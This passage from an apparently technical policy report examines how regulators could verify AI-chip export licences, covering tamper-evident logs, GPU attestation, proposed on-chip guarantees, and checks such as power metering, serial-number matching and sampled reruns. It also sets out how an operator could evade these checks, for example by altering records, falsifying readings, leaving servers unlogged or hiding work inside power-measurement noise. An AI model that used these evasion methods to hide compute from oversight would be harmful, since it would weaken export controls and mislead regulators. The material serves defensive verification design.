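If the retailer did all its writing on the same 20 chips, those chips would probably stand out over a month, but spreading the writing evenly over all 2,000 could make the signal too small to distinguish from the errors.

The exclusion may also depend on what a model *can* do. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the exclusion doesn't cover systems that incorporate AI models capable of generating new content. WilmerHale describes the systems it doesn't cover as those designed or used to generate new content. Under Asianet Newsable's wording, the retailer could lose the exclusion by building a language model into its ranking software, even if the model never generated any content. Telemetry would then have no generation to detect.

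Telemetry is better at casting doubt on a report than at confirming it. If the retailer said its chips were serving shoppers in one country, but they were as busy at four in the morning as during the day, an auditor could ask why. Overnight retraining might be an innocent explanation, but the retailer would find it harder to explain 2,000 chips training in step for two months without a break.

To confirm that the system only recommends, an inspector would need to examine the model and its serving software to check whether they can produce anything except catalogue items. A sample of requests and outputs would show what the system does in practice. The operator could also configure the network so that only lists of product numbers can leave the cluster. All of this would be easier if the recommender ran on its own servers under a separate account.

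### Purpose, capability and military use

Rahman and Tajdari present it as an advantage that their nine counters reveal nothing about a model's parameters or training data, because this protects customers' privacy. Without that information, the counters also can't show what a model is for.

Export controls often depend on who a workload is for and how the results will be used. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement in which BIS treated training AI models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries as a red flag, out of concern that the work might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A classifier might establish that a tenant is training a model, but whether the red flag applies depends on the customer, and whether the concern is justified depends on what the customer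 does with the model. If one tenant trains a model on satellite images to estimate harvests and another trains the same network on similar images to find air defences, the traces could be practically identical.

Telemetry also gives only a rough idea of a model's capabilities. The FLOP total limits what a tenant could have trained from scratch, but the tenant may have started from an existing model. At six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. One server with eight H100s could do that in just over four hours at 40% utilisation. Such a job would look trivial in the records, but it could adapt a freely available model to a specific military task.

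| Question | What telemetry can contribute | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model for? | Very little | Training data, contracts, interviews with developers |
| What can it do? | A rough limit on what the tenant trained from scratch | Tests of the model, and the model it started from |
| Who will use it? | Nothing direct | Ownership checks, delivery records, the user's own contracts |
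| Does it have a military use? | Possible contradictions in the tenant's account | The user's identity and military links, training data, intelligence reports |

The regulator would learn more about the finished model's capabilities by testing it than from any amount of telemetry, but the tenant would have to provide access. Even then, a model that can analyse satellite images well may have only civilian users. To establish a military end use, BIS would usually have to investigate the company that receives the model.

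## Protecting logs from alteration and forgery

An operator with a motive to mislead the regulator usually has administrator rights on the machines that write the usage log and physical access to them.

Suppose a licence forbids an operator to give a certain Chinese company more than 12,000,000 TPP. The operator rents the company 100 servers anyway, which hold 800 H100s, or 12,665,600 TPP. It would like the log to show only 88 servers, with 704 chips and 11,145,728 TPP. It could try any of these:

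- *Alteration*: the logging system correctly records 100 servers, and the operator later changes the entry to 88.
- *False readings*: the operator feeds the logging system data that makes 12 of the servers look idle.
- *Omission*: the operator never connects 12 of the servers to the logging system.

The inspector might see the same 88 busy servers in each case, but the cases need very different remedies. Cryptography can expose alteration with almost no overhead. False readings are much harder to deal with, because the protection has to start inside the chip. Neither remedy helps to find servers omitted from the log, because that takes evidence from outside it. The next section covers omission.

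### Chaining the records together

A *hash function* turns any text or file into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing one character of the input gives a completely different digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

If the log stored a separate digest for each record, the operator could delete a record and its digest together. A *hash chain* prevents this by including the previous digest in each new one:

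h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the digest stored with record i, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value, such as a string of zeros.

The table shows a log of three records before and after the operator changes "100 servers" to "88 servers" in record 2. The digests are invented and much shorter than real ones.

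| Record | Content | Original digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 December: account T-0417, 32 servers | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 2 December: account T-0522, 100 servers (changed to 88) | a93f | 5b60 |
| 3 | 3 December: account T-0417, 32 servers | 04d8 | e217 |

If the operator edits record 2 but leaves the digests unchanged, an auditor who repeats the calculation will get 5b60 where the log has a93f. If the operator replaces that digest too, the auditor will get e217 instead of 04d8 for the unedited record 3, because its digest depends on record 2's digest.

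### Lodging a digest outside

The operator can also replace the digest 04d8. The log then contains the false record and three digests that match it, so the auditor's calculation will not reveal the change. The hash function is public, so anyone who holds the whole log can rebuild the chain. An ordinary computer could do this for a million short records in a few seconds.

To prevent this, someone outside the operator's control has to hold a digest from before the edit. If the operator sent 04d8 to BIS on the evening of 3 December, it can still rebuild the chain the following week, but the rebuilt chain will end in e217. To match the digest BIS holds, the operator would have to find different records that also end in 04d8, which the hash function makes impractical.

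The operator can rewrite any record until it lodges a digest covering it. That gives it up to a day if it lodges a digest every midnight, or up to an hour if it lodges one every hour. Hourly digests for five years would take up only about 1.4 megabytes. Frequent digests also help to locate a change. If the digest for 1 December still matches and the one for 2 December doesn't, the operator altered something that it recorded between the two.

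Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that a machine with a fast and reliable connection could send every entry to a trusted computer immediately. Most AI data centres have such a connection, and usage records are small. The main reason to send digests instead is confidentiality, since a digest doesn't contain the tenant's name or working hours. Someone could guess a short, predictable record and test the guess against its digest, so the logging system should add a random number to each record. A data centre without an outside connection could lodge digests too. Schneier and Kelsey's opening message, for example, can travel by courier on a disk, or somebody can read a version of about 22 digits over the telephone.

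Several operators could also record each other's digests. Schneier and Kelsey describe a variation in which two machines each enter the current digest of the other's log into their own. An operator could then rewrite last month's entries undetected only with the help of every other operator that had recorded its digests since.

A lodged digest establishes only what the log contained when the digest was made. None of these protections shows that a record was true when the operator wrote it.

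### Proving one record without showing the rest

To check a single record in a hash chain, an auditor needs all the records or digests between it and the lodged digest. That is slow for a long log. A *Merkle tree* solves the problem by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one digest is left at the top. With four records, it looks like this:

```
          k
        /   \
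       g     h
      / \   / \
     a   b c   d
     |   | |   |
     1   2 3   4
```

Here a, b, c and d are the digests of the records. g is the digest of a and b joined together, h is the digest of c and d joined together, and k is the digest of g and h joined together. The operator submits only k.

If an inspector asks for record 3, the operator hands over the record and two digests, d and g. The inspector hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get h, and combines g with h. If the result is k, record 3 was in the log when the operator lodged k. The inspector does not need to see records 1, 2 or 4.

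Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof. A log of a million records takes about 20 doublings, so about 20 digests, or 640 bytes, prove that a record belongs to it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) compared a hash chain with their tree on a log of 80 million events. To prove that one event was in the log, the hash chain could need 800 megabytes of data, while the tree needed three kilobytes.

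The operator can also prove that it has only added to the log. Suppose the log has grown from four records to seven. If k is the top digest for the first four records and l is the top digest for records 5 to 7, the new top digest for the whole log is the hash of k and l. An auditor who kept k from the earlier visit needs only l to check that the first four records are unchanged. For a log of a million records, such a proof takes at most 21 digests.

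Logging speed shouldn't be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. A site with 1,000 chips that logged one entry per chip per minute would produce about 17 entries a second.

Crosby and Wallach assume that the company keeping the log is completely untrustworthy, but their design needs at least one honest auditor to collect the top digests and demand proofs. An operator that knows nobody will check a digest can tamper with the records it covers. A licence condition would therefore have to require the operator to produce the digests, and also name who receives them and who checks them.

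### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey's own design adds a secret key that changes with every entry. At the start, the logging machine shares a key A(0) with a trusted computer. It uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for each entry, which nobody can produce without that key. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

A(i+1) = H(A(i))

The hash function works in only one direction, so somebody who breaks into the machine after entry 500 can find A(501) but can't work back to A(500). The intruder therefore can't forge or alter any of the first 500 entries without detection. The trusted computer still has A(0), so it can calculate every later key and check the whole log.

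The method also reveals when a log has been cut short. If an intruder deletes the last 50 entries of a simple hash chain, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a finished log must end with a closing entry that carries the right authentication code. An intruder who arrives after the machine has erased the old keys can't forge that closing entry at an earlier point in the log. The deleted entries are still lost, since no cryptographic method can stop the owner of a disk from wiping it, but the trusted computer will detect that some are missing.

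Schneier and Kelsey designed this scheme for a machine that is secure until an attacker takes it over, and they say that nothing can protect entries written after that. An operator with a motive to cheat controls its logging machine from the first day, so it can copy the first key, A(0), before the machine erases it, and then forge any entry. Erasable keys therefore protect an honest operator against a hacker or a dishonest employee, but they protect the regulator against the operator only if the key sits in hardware that the operator can't read.

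### Public logs

An operator could record its digests in a public log instead of sending them to BIS, which might suit a host country that doesn't want to depend on an American agency. The best-known model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Companies that issue certificates enter them in the logs, and anyone can search the logs for certificates that shouldn't have been issued. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies the system's Merkle trees and proofs and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, describes Trillian, an open-source program for running such logs.

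A dishonest party running a Certificate Transparency log could show different versions of it to different people, and each version would pass every test. Laurie and colleagues say that users must therefore treat a log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms solve the problem. An operator that kept its own log could likewise give BIS one top digest and the host government another. The two governments would find out as soon as they compared digests. If the operator had to publish a single digest where everyone could see it, each government could check the digest it received against the public one without contacting the other.

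The comparison with website certificates is limited. A bank has a strong reason to search the logs for a false certificate in its name. Web browsers are also meant to refuse certificates that don't appear in a log, which gives website owners a reason to insist on logging. But a tenant that secretly exceeds the computing threshold has no reason to complain if the operator leaves out its usage, and its chips will work just as well without a log entry.

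### From a key in the chip to a signed report

To trust the readings themselves, a regulator needs evidence that originates in the chip, before the operator's software handles it. Attestation provides some of this evidence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how attestation works on the H100. NVIDIA publishes few details, so the researchers reconstructed the design from patents, open-source code and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip.

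1. **A key in the chip.** During manufacture, each chip receives a unique secret key in the form of microscopic fuses. Only a security processor on the chip can use the key. NVIDIA issues a certificate that ties it to a genuine GPU.
2. **Signed firmware.** Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip's own small processors. When the chip starts, permanent code checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. Each stage then checks the next.
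3. **Measured boot.** The chip hashes its firmware and settings. It also mixes its secret key with some of these measurements to derive a second key for signing reports, so different firmware should lead to a different signing key.
4. **A signed report.** The chip signs a report that contains 64 measurements and identifies the versions of its driver and firmware.
5. **A remote check.** The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It then checks the report's signature and compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. If one differs, the chip isn't in the expected state.

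A regulator acting as the verifier would also send a fresh random number for the chip to include in its report. Otherwise the operator could answer every request with an old report from a day when the machine was in order.

The regulator has to trust NVIDIA, because NVIDIA issues the certificates, signs the firmware and supplies the reference values. NVIDIA also earns money from the sales that BIS is policing. BIS may be comfortable relying on NVIDIA anyway, but a foreign government might be less so.

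The H100 therefore has the hardware for attestation, even though NVIDIA offers it in Fleet Intelligence only for newer generations.

### Are the usage counters signed?

For usage logging, the chip would also have to sign its readings. A signed reading might contain the chip's identity, the number of cycles its matrix units had been busy since the chip started, the time, a serial number for the reading and the regulator's random number. If the operator changed the count, the signature would no longer match, and deleting a reading would leave a gap in the serial numbers.

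NVIDIA's current chips don't appear to sign their usage counter readings. In Gu and colleagues' account of the H100, the 64 measurements in the chip's attestation report are hashes of components such as firmware and settings, and the rest of the report identifies software versions. Gu and colleagues mention no usage counters. This is an inference from a reconstruction of the design, since NVIDIA hasn't published a full specification. If it is right, the counter readings leave the chip unsigned and then pass through software that the operator or its tenant can change.

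An operator could then have a chip that passes daily attestation while an agent reports only half of the chip's real activity. The regulator would know that the chip was genuine and ran NVIDIA's firmware, but would have no reliable information about how much it was used.

| What the operator might falsify | Protection | Available on the H100? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's identity | Key in the fuses and NVIDIA's certificate | Yes |
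| The chip's firmware | Signed firmware and measured boot | Yes |
| The driver or logging agent | Running both in an attested environment | Yes, with confidential computing switched on |
| A reading after it leaves the chip | The chip's signature on the reading | Apparently not |
| The hardware itself | Sealed enclosure | No |

### Running the logger where the operator can't change it

*Confidential computing*, in the third row of the table, uses the server's processor to create a virtual machine that the server's owner can't read or alter. NVIDIA has extended this protection to its GPUs since the H100 generation. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the processor signs a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, and the GPU supplies its own attestation report. The protection now includes encrypted links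 between GPUs in the same system. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time on their H100 server because it didn't yet support larger configurations.

A regulator could use this to get fairly trustworthy readings from today's chips. It would approve a software package containing the driver and a logging program. The operator would load the package into a protected virtual machine, and the two attestations would show that the right software was running on genuine hardware. The logging program could then sign its readings with a key that never left the virtual machine. To falsify the readings, the operator would have to break into the protected environment, which is much harder than editing a configuration file. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, that are developing similar records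 of how a developer trained a model.

The arrangement would be awkward. Confidential computing protects a tenant from the company whose servers it rents, so the tenant normally decides what runs inside the virtual machine. Here the tenant would have to accept a program chosen by a foreign regulator alongside its own model. The regulator would also have to approve every new version of the driver, because each has a different measurement. And as Petrie and Aarne point out, nothing prevents a developer from running other software that lacks the logging program. The regulator would have no attested record for those hours and would have to ask what the chips were doing.

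The protection also has weaknesses. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but not most of the accompanying information. An attacker who controls the server could change that information so that commands arrive out of order, more than once or not at all, but couldn't rewrite the commands themselves. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing them.

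### When the operator can open the server

Companies that sell confidential computing design it for customers who rent from a reputable cloud provider. They assume that a dishonest administrator might tamper with software and even unplug a GPU. Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe its connections. They add that such attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

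An operator under an export licence has the servers in its own building for years and may be able to afford to ruin a few while tampering with them. In 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server could obtain secret attestation keys and forge evidence that NVIDIA's GPU protection also relies on. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside the scope of their products' protections.

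Petrie and Aarne reach a similar judgement about attested software in general. They expect it to be quick to deploy but probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. They think it might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the system. Export licences are a harder case because the operator is abroad and its government may not mind if it cheats.

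### Proposals for logging in the chip

Several groups have proposed hardware that would keep trustworthy usage records itself. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that chips already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that RAND, an American research organisation, found such counters on the H100 for floating-point operations, memory access, traffic and power, and suggested adding logic that stops the chip at a maximum set by a licence. The paper rates this design as the weakest against a determined adversary, because engineers built the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware.

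The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. It considered tamper-evident chips, on which interference leaves permanent traces, a feasible next step for places that inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations could become tamper-proof and require fewer visits. In a second report that year, CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department define a set of hardware security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to develop features that a usage-logging condition could rely on.

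A third design spreads the security over the whole chip in small blocks, each of which counts down an allowance as the chip works and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that these blocks would have no common protective shell, so an attacker could physically reach each one.

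### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which adds two parts to an AI chip or group of chips. The *guarantee processor*, which is small and openly documented, monitors the data going in and out and checks whether the chip's use complies with agreed rules. The *secure enclosure* is a sealed case around the processor and the chip or chips.

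The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one has sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and acts as soon as they detect an intrusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that wipes the private key the chip uses to sign its records, and that can also be set to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking past use, which is all a usage log does. This helps a licence condition, since buyers might well refuse a chip that can destroy itself.

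Petrie and Aarne also explain how such a system could count operations across a cluster without counting any twice. Each guarantee processor would keep a separate figure for every chip that has contributed to its data. It would attach this list to whatever it sends, and the recipient would keep the higher figure wherever two lists differ. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. A's list then shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. If each message carried only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

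This would give a regulator a measured total instead of an estimate. An operator could still save a half-trained model and reload it as ordinary data, so that the count restarts at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that either an auditor vouch for large amounts of incoming data or the system delay it for months. If each run had to stop at 10^26 operations and the delay were three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 this way.

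### How far along are these designs?

None of them is ready to be written into a licence. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated on-chip metering as requiring research and development and cited an earlier finding that no functional prototypes existed. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power from outside the chip. It may be useful for checking other readings, but it isn't a sealed chip that signs its own usage log.

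| Item | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party project to build a working flexHEG | $10–100 million | Petrie and Aarne |
| Adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI servers | 2–10 person-years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Designing the guarantee processor | 10–40 person-years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Deployment by firmware update or added parts, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
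| Building it into new chips until they displace older ones in frontier AI | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Developing on-chip mechanisms at leading chip companies | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

The cost is small compared with what AI companies spend on data centres, so time is the bigger problem. The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years includes one to four years to change the chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced models. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

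Retrofitting a guarantee processor would be faster than building one into new GPUs. In one proposal, the preferred place for it is the network card, because data passes through the card on the way to other servers and a data centre can replace it without a new GPU. But somebody has to seal the card in an enclosure with the chips. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or cooling liquid through while keeping tools out. Technicians also have to replace broken parts, and every repair is an opportunity to tamper. Sealing a whole rack would be simpler than sealing each chip, but an attacker would then have to defeat only one enclosure to reach all the GPUs inside.

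Petrie and Aarne report that four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, and that nobody had publicly broken them. They still think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

### What works today, and against whom

The protection that exists today depends on who is trying to cheat and when:

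| Who interferes | Changing a record after its digest is lodged | Falsifying a reading before it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Employee without administrator rights | Detectable | Difficult |
| Operator's administrator, using software only | Detectable | Easy with ordinary telemetry, much harder with an attested logging program |
| Operator willing to open its servers | Detectable | Possible, even with attestation |
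| Operator with a government's help | Detectable | Possible, and perhaps even with future sealed chips |

Tampering is "detectable" only if an outside party holds the digests and checks them. If one does, software that has existed for years can make a log tamper-evident against everyone in the table. BIS could require hourly digests in the next licence it issues, and would have little reason not to.

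No product on the market makes the readings tamper-resistant against an owner with time, skill and basic tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that regulators should instead aim for the standard of nuclear inspections, where seals and cameras don't stop a country from diverting material but make it hard to do so unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne also suggest adapting these seals and cameras, and note that data centres usually have cameras already. They expect that an operator would struggle to tamper with a large fraction of its chips without being caught. But the operator described at the start of this section needs to falsify the readings of only 12 out of 100 servers, so an inspector who checked a handful of seals could easily miss them.

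## Finding missing or false records by independent checks

If an operator connects only 88 of its 100 servers to the logging system, an auditor can find the other 12 using the supplier's sales records, the electricity supply or a count of the machines. To find false entries about logged servers, the auditor must instead repeat some of the recorded work and compare the results.

### Matching serial numbers

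Suppose the operator bought only those 100 servers. The auditor obtains four lists of chips:

| List | Who produces it | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment records | Supplier | 800 |
| Signed Fleet Intelligence inventory | NVIDIA, from the machines the operator enrolled | 704 |
| Usage log | Operator | 704 |
| Physical count | Inspector | 752 |

The agreement between the inventory and the log is weak evidence that either is complete, because the operator chose which machines to include in both. Comparing serial numbers across all four lists is more useful. Six servers are in the hall but not in the log, so the operator has to explain why it never connected them. Another six appear only in the supplier's records. They may be away for repair, which should be documented, or the operator may have sold them.

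On chips that support it, attestation stops an operator from listing a chip it no longer has, but it can't reveal a chip the operator never enrolled.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) says an inspector should compare each chip's serial number with the one requested, read its logs and look for signs of tampering. An operator that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the servers to a neutral site. The inspector should also ask to see chips from the supplier's list, which would reveal the six absent servers, and look up machines from the hall in the log, which would reveal the six unconnected ones.

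NVIDIA's post-shipment inspections check that its products remain in authorised locations, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*. An inspection is strong evidence of where the chips were that day. But an operator with several sites and enough warning could move servers to the site about to be inspected, so short notice or simultaneous visits would help.

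These checks miss chips that were never on the supplier's list, such as smuggled ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, far more than the 758 H100s a tenant needs to exceed BIS's threshold.

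### How large a hidden cluster would show in the electricity

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the power draw of one H100 at 700 watts, and the rest of the server adds to that. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts of computing equipment for a real site where Google's own chips are equivalent to 199,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100 equivalent.

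At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 758 hidden H100s would draw about 985 kilowatts. Whether an auditor would notice depends on how accurately they can predict the site's consumption from the log. The prediction will never be exact, because cooling needs change with the weather and equally busy chips can draw different amounts of power. The table assumes that honest sites stay within 5% of the prediction and ignores the power used for cooling.

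| Declared H100s | Expected draw | Normal variation (5%) | Hidden H100s that fit within it | Extra draw from 758 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 65 kW | 50 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 650 kW | 500 | 7.6% |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 6.5 MW | 5,000 | 0.76% |

A cluster just over the threshold would be obvious at the smallest site, noticeable at the middle one and invisible at the largest. Averaging over several months reduces random errors but not constant ones, such as an overestimate of how much power each server needs. The operator could also slow its declared machines to offset the power used by the hidden ones, or run the hidden ones from a separate generator.

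The electricity reading should come from the utility or from a meter the auditor has sealed, because the operator controls its own rack meters. A site total like the one Malaysia plans to require would be enough. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the flow and temperature of the cooling water provide a second estimate of electricity use, but the operator usually owns those sensors too.

### Hidden work on declared chips

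An operator can also run unrecorded work on chips that are in the log. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much of it a trusted power meter could miss, using measurements from NVIDIA's A100. They give the operator three ways to save energy for hidden work:

- At 16 bits, one operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. The operator can run the declared work cheaply while the auditor has to allow for the expensive case.
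- The chip's draw without declared work could vary by 41.2 watts.
- The cheapest hidden operation, an 8-bit multiplication of zeros, took about 0.51 picojoules.

Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The energy saved could pay for hidden work equal to

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

of the chip's 16-bit capacity, where 0.26 comes from the 41.2 watts. The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time, which limits it to 2 × (1 − *h*), because the A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast. The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. If the declared work really fills the chip, there is no room for any.

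The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic, because multiplying zeros has little practical use. But a schedule the researchers designed to match the energy of honest work still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 when they assumed, along with other restrictions, that the auditor could also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions. A power meter is therefore much more useful when somebody also checks that the declared work took place.

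### Network links, satellites and staff

| Check | What it measures | Finest detail | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Total draw | Whole site, or one feed | Utility, auditor or operator | Chips on another supply |
| Cooling | Heat removed | Site or hall | Usually the operator | Chips cooled separately |
| Taps on outside links | Data entering and leaving | Individual messages | Operator and auditor jointly, in the best designs | Results that leave on a disk |
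| Satellite and thermal images | Buildings, cooling plant, heat | Sites of about 10 MW | Satellite owner | Small sites, and who uses large ones |
| Inspection | Chips present | One chip, on one day | Inspector, if admitted | Other sites and other days |
| Staff reports | What employees saw | Varies | The employee | Whatever a few loyal people keep to themselves |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every network link between a data centre and the outside world. The device sends the auditor a digest of each message, while the operator keeps the message itself. The auditor can later select digests and demand the matching messages, and a separate secure facility checks whether the declared work accounts for them. Passive optical splitters let the auditor and operator check each other's equipment, so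 they don't need a processor that both trust.

The device also rewrites packet headers and changes packet timing, because an operator could hide data in either. It wouldn't stop an undeclared job from running, but would make the results harder to get out. The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need only a few months to build a demonstration version.

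Satellites can find large undeclared sites without the host country's help. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one automated classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s, needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A one-megawatt site has chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket, so satellites would probably miss a cluster at BIS's threshold.

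An operator that wants to hide a larger site can disguise it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an ordinary industrial building is an easier hiding place than a mine or the seabed, because deliveries and staff don't attract attention there. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave Epoch "in the dark about who uses it".

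Staff may know where the machines are and who uses them. A technician who installs 12 servers and never sees them in the monitoring system has evidence that records are missing. Whether the technician reports it depends on the protection and rewards on offer. A small cluster needs few people to run it, so fewer people are in a position to report a problem.

### Rerunning a random sample

To test whether recorded work really happened, an auditor can rerun parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, illustrates the method:

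1. The developer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of training steps. For each segment, it saves the model at the start and end and a list of the data used.
2. After each pass through the training data, it combines the saved checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the top digest.
3. A random number that didn't exist until then, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments the auditor will check. The developer keeps those and can delete the rest.
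4. The auditor checks the files against the digest, loads the starting model and repeats the steps. The result should end up close to the recorded one.

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the auditor checks *n* at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 1% false segments and 300 samples, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| False segments | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one |
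|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the log. About 300 are enough whether the log has 100,000 segments or 100 million. The formula also works for physical inspections. If 6% of the chips at a large site are missing, an inspector who asks to see 49 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

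The result depends on several assumptions:

- The operator can't predict the sample. If it could, it would only need to make those segments honest.
- A rerun exposes every false segment it covers. If half of them pass, the auditor needs 598 samples instead of 299.
- Honest segments pass. If 1% of them fail by accident, 300 samples will produce about three false alarms.
- The false segments are in the log. An omitted job has no segments to draw, so no amount of sampling will find it.

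An operator can also keep *f* very small. If it falsifies one segment in 100,000, a check of 300 samples has only a 0.3% chance of finding a false one.

### Shavit's stored weight snapshots

Shavit's 2023 proposal addressed omitted jobs by having the chips keep evidence of what they ran. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the work, copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory to the operator's storage, and record a digest of the copy. The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. If an inspector found a digest on a chip, the operator would have to produce a transcript that led to those weights, which in theory it couldn't fake.

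A large training run uses many chips, so an inspector can detect it by finding just one chip that took part. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of finding one within 30 days if each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average. To detect a run the size of the one for Google's PaLM model (2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, close to what 758 H100s can do in 90 days), inspectors would need to make 29 chip inspections a year at an operator with 1,000 H100s and about 2,980 at one with 100,000.

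The guarantee covers only runs that use at least twice the permitted computation, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit don't show a violation. Shavit also had no reliable way for the firmware to tell training from work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many of the chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

### Why reruns rarely match exactly

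Both snapshots and sampled reruns depend on repeating a calculation, but GPUs don't always produce exactly the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because the 1 is lost in rounding, and 1 if it subtracts first. A GPU splits long sums among many units, and the order can change with the chip, the software and the number of requests the GPU processes together.

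The auditor therefore often has to accept small differences. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) proposes setting how differences are measured and how large they may be before the rerun. Its main lesson is that more samples won't help if the tolerance is wide enough for a false result to pass.

Recent work on inference has reduced the problem:

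- *DiFR* (2025) compares a model's output with that of a trusted copy using the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model that somebody had compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly.
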